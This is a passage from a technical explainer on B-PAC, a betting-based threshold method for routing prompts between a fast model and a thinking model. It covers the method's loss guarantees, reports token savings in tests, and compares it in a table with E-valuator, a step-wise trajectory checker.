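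If the prompts are independent draws from one source, B-PAC has a 90% probability of keeping the loss relative to the thinking model within the tolerance at every point in the stream. Like its predecessor, it does not bound how often the thinking model is wrong.

Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for prompts that change over time, but it bounds a weighted average of past losses, not the loss on the next prompt. If many prompts were easy, that average can stay low despite a recent rise in errors. This version also needs stronger evidence, because with 20 equally weighted candidates, an account must reach 200 instead of 10. Yu and colleagues recommend the original rule even for changing data because it kept losses within the tolerance in their experiments, although their proof does not cover that use.

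In one test on a mixture of general instructions and harder reasoning tasks, B-PAC called the thinking model on 19% of prompts and saved 41% of the tokens. The fixed threshold from the earlier method saved almost nothing because the researchers had calibrated it on the harder tasks. When prompts became harder over time, the fixed threshold exceeded a 5% tolerance and B-PAC did not. Both tests violate the fixed threshold's assumptions, so they show the value of adapting but don't compare the methods under equal conditions.

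### A stream of prompts and the steps of one trajectory

Both B-PAC and E-valuator accumulate evidence with bets, and their researchers describe such guarantees as "anytime-valid", but the evidence concerns different things.

| | E-valuator | B-PAC |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence comes from | Each step of one trajectory | Each new prompt |
| Null hypothesis | This trajectory is correct | This threshold is unsafe |
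| Strong evidence leads the system to | Reject the trajectory | Adopt the threshold |
| Error rate | False alarm rate | Average loss relative to the thinking model |

B-PAC checks each fast answer once, after the model has finished it. Its guarantee would not cover a system that checked uncertainty every 100 tokens and committed to the fast model at the first low value. To cover that system, B-PAC would have to compare its candidate thresholds with the lowest uncertainty over each whole trajectory. E-valuator can check a trajectory at every step, but it takes its threshold from one calibration set and does not use later prompts to detect whether that threshold has become unsafe.
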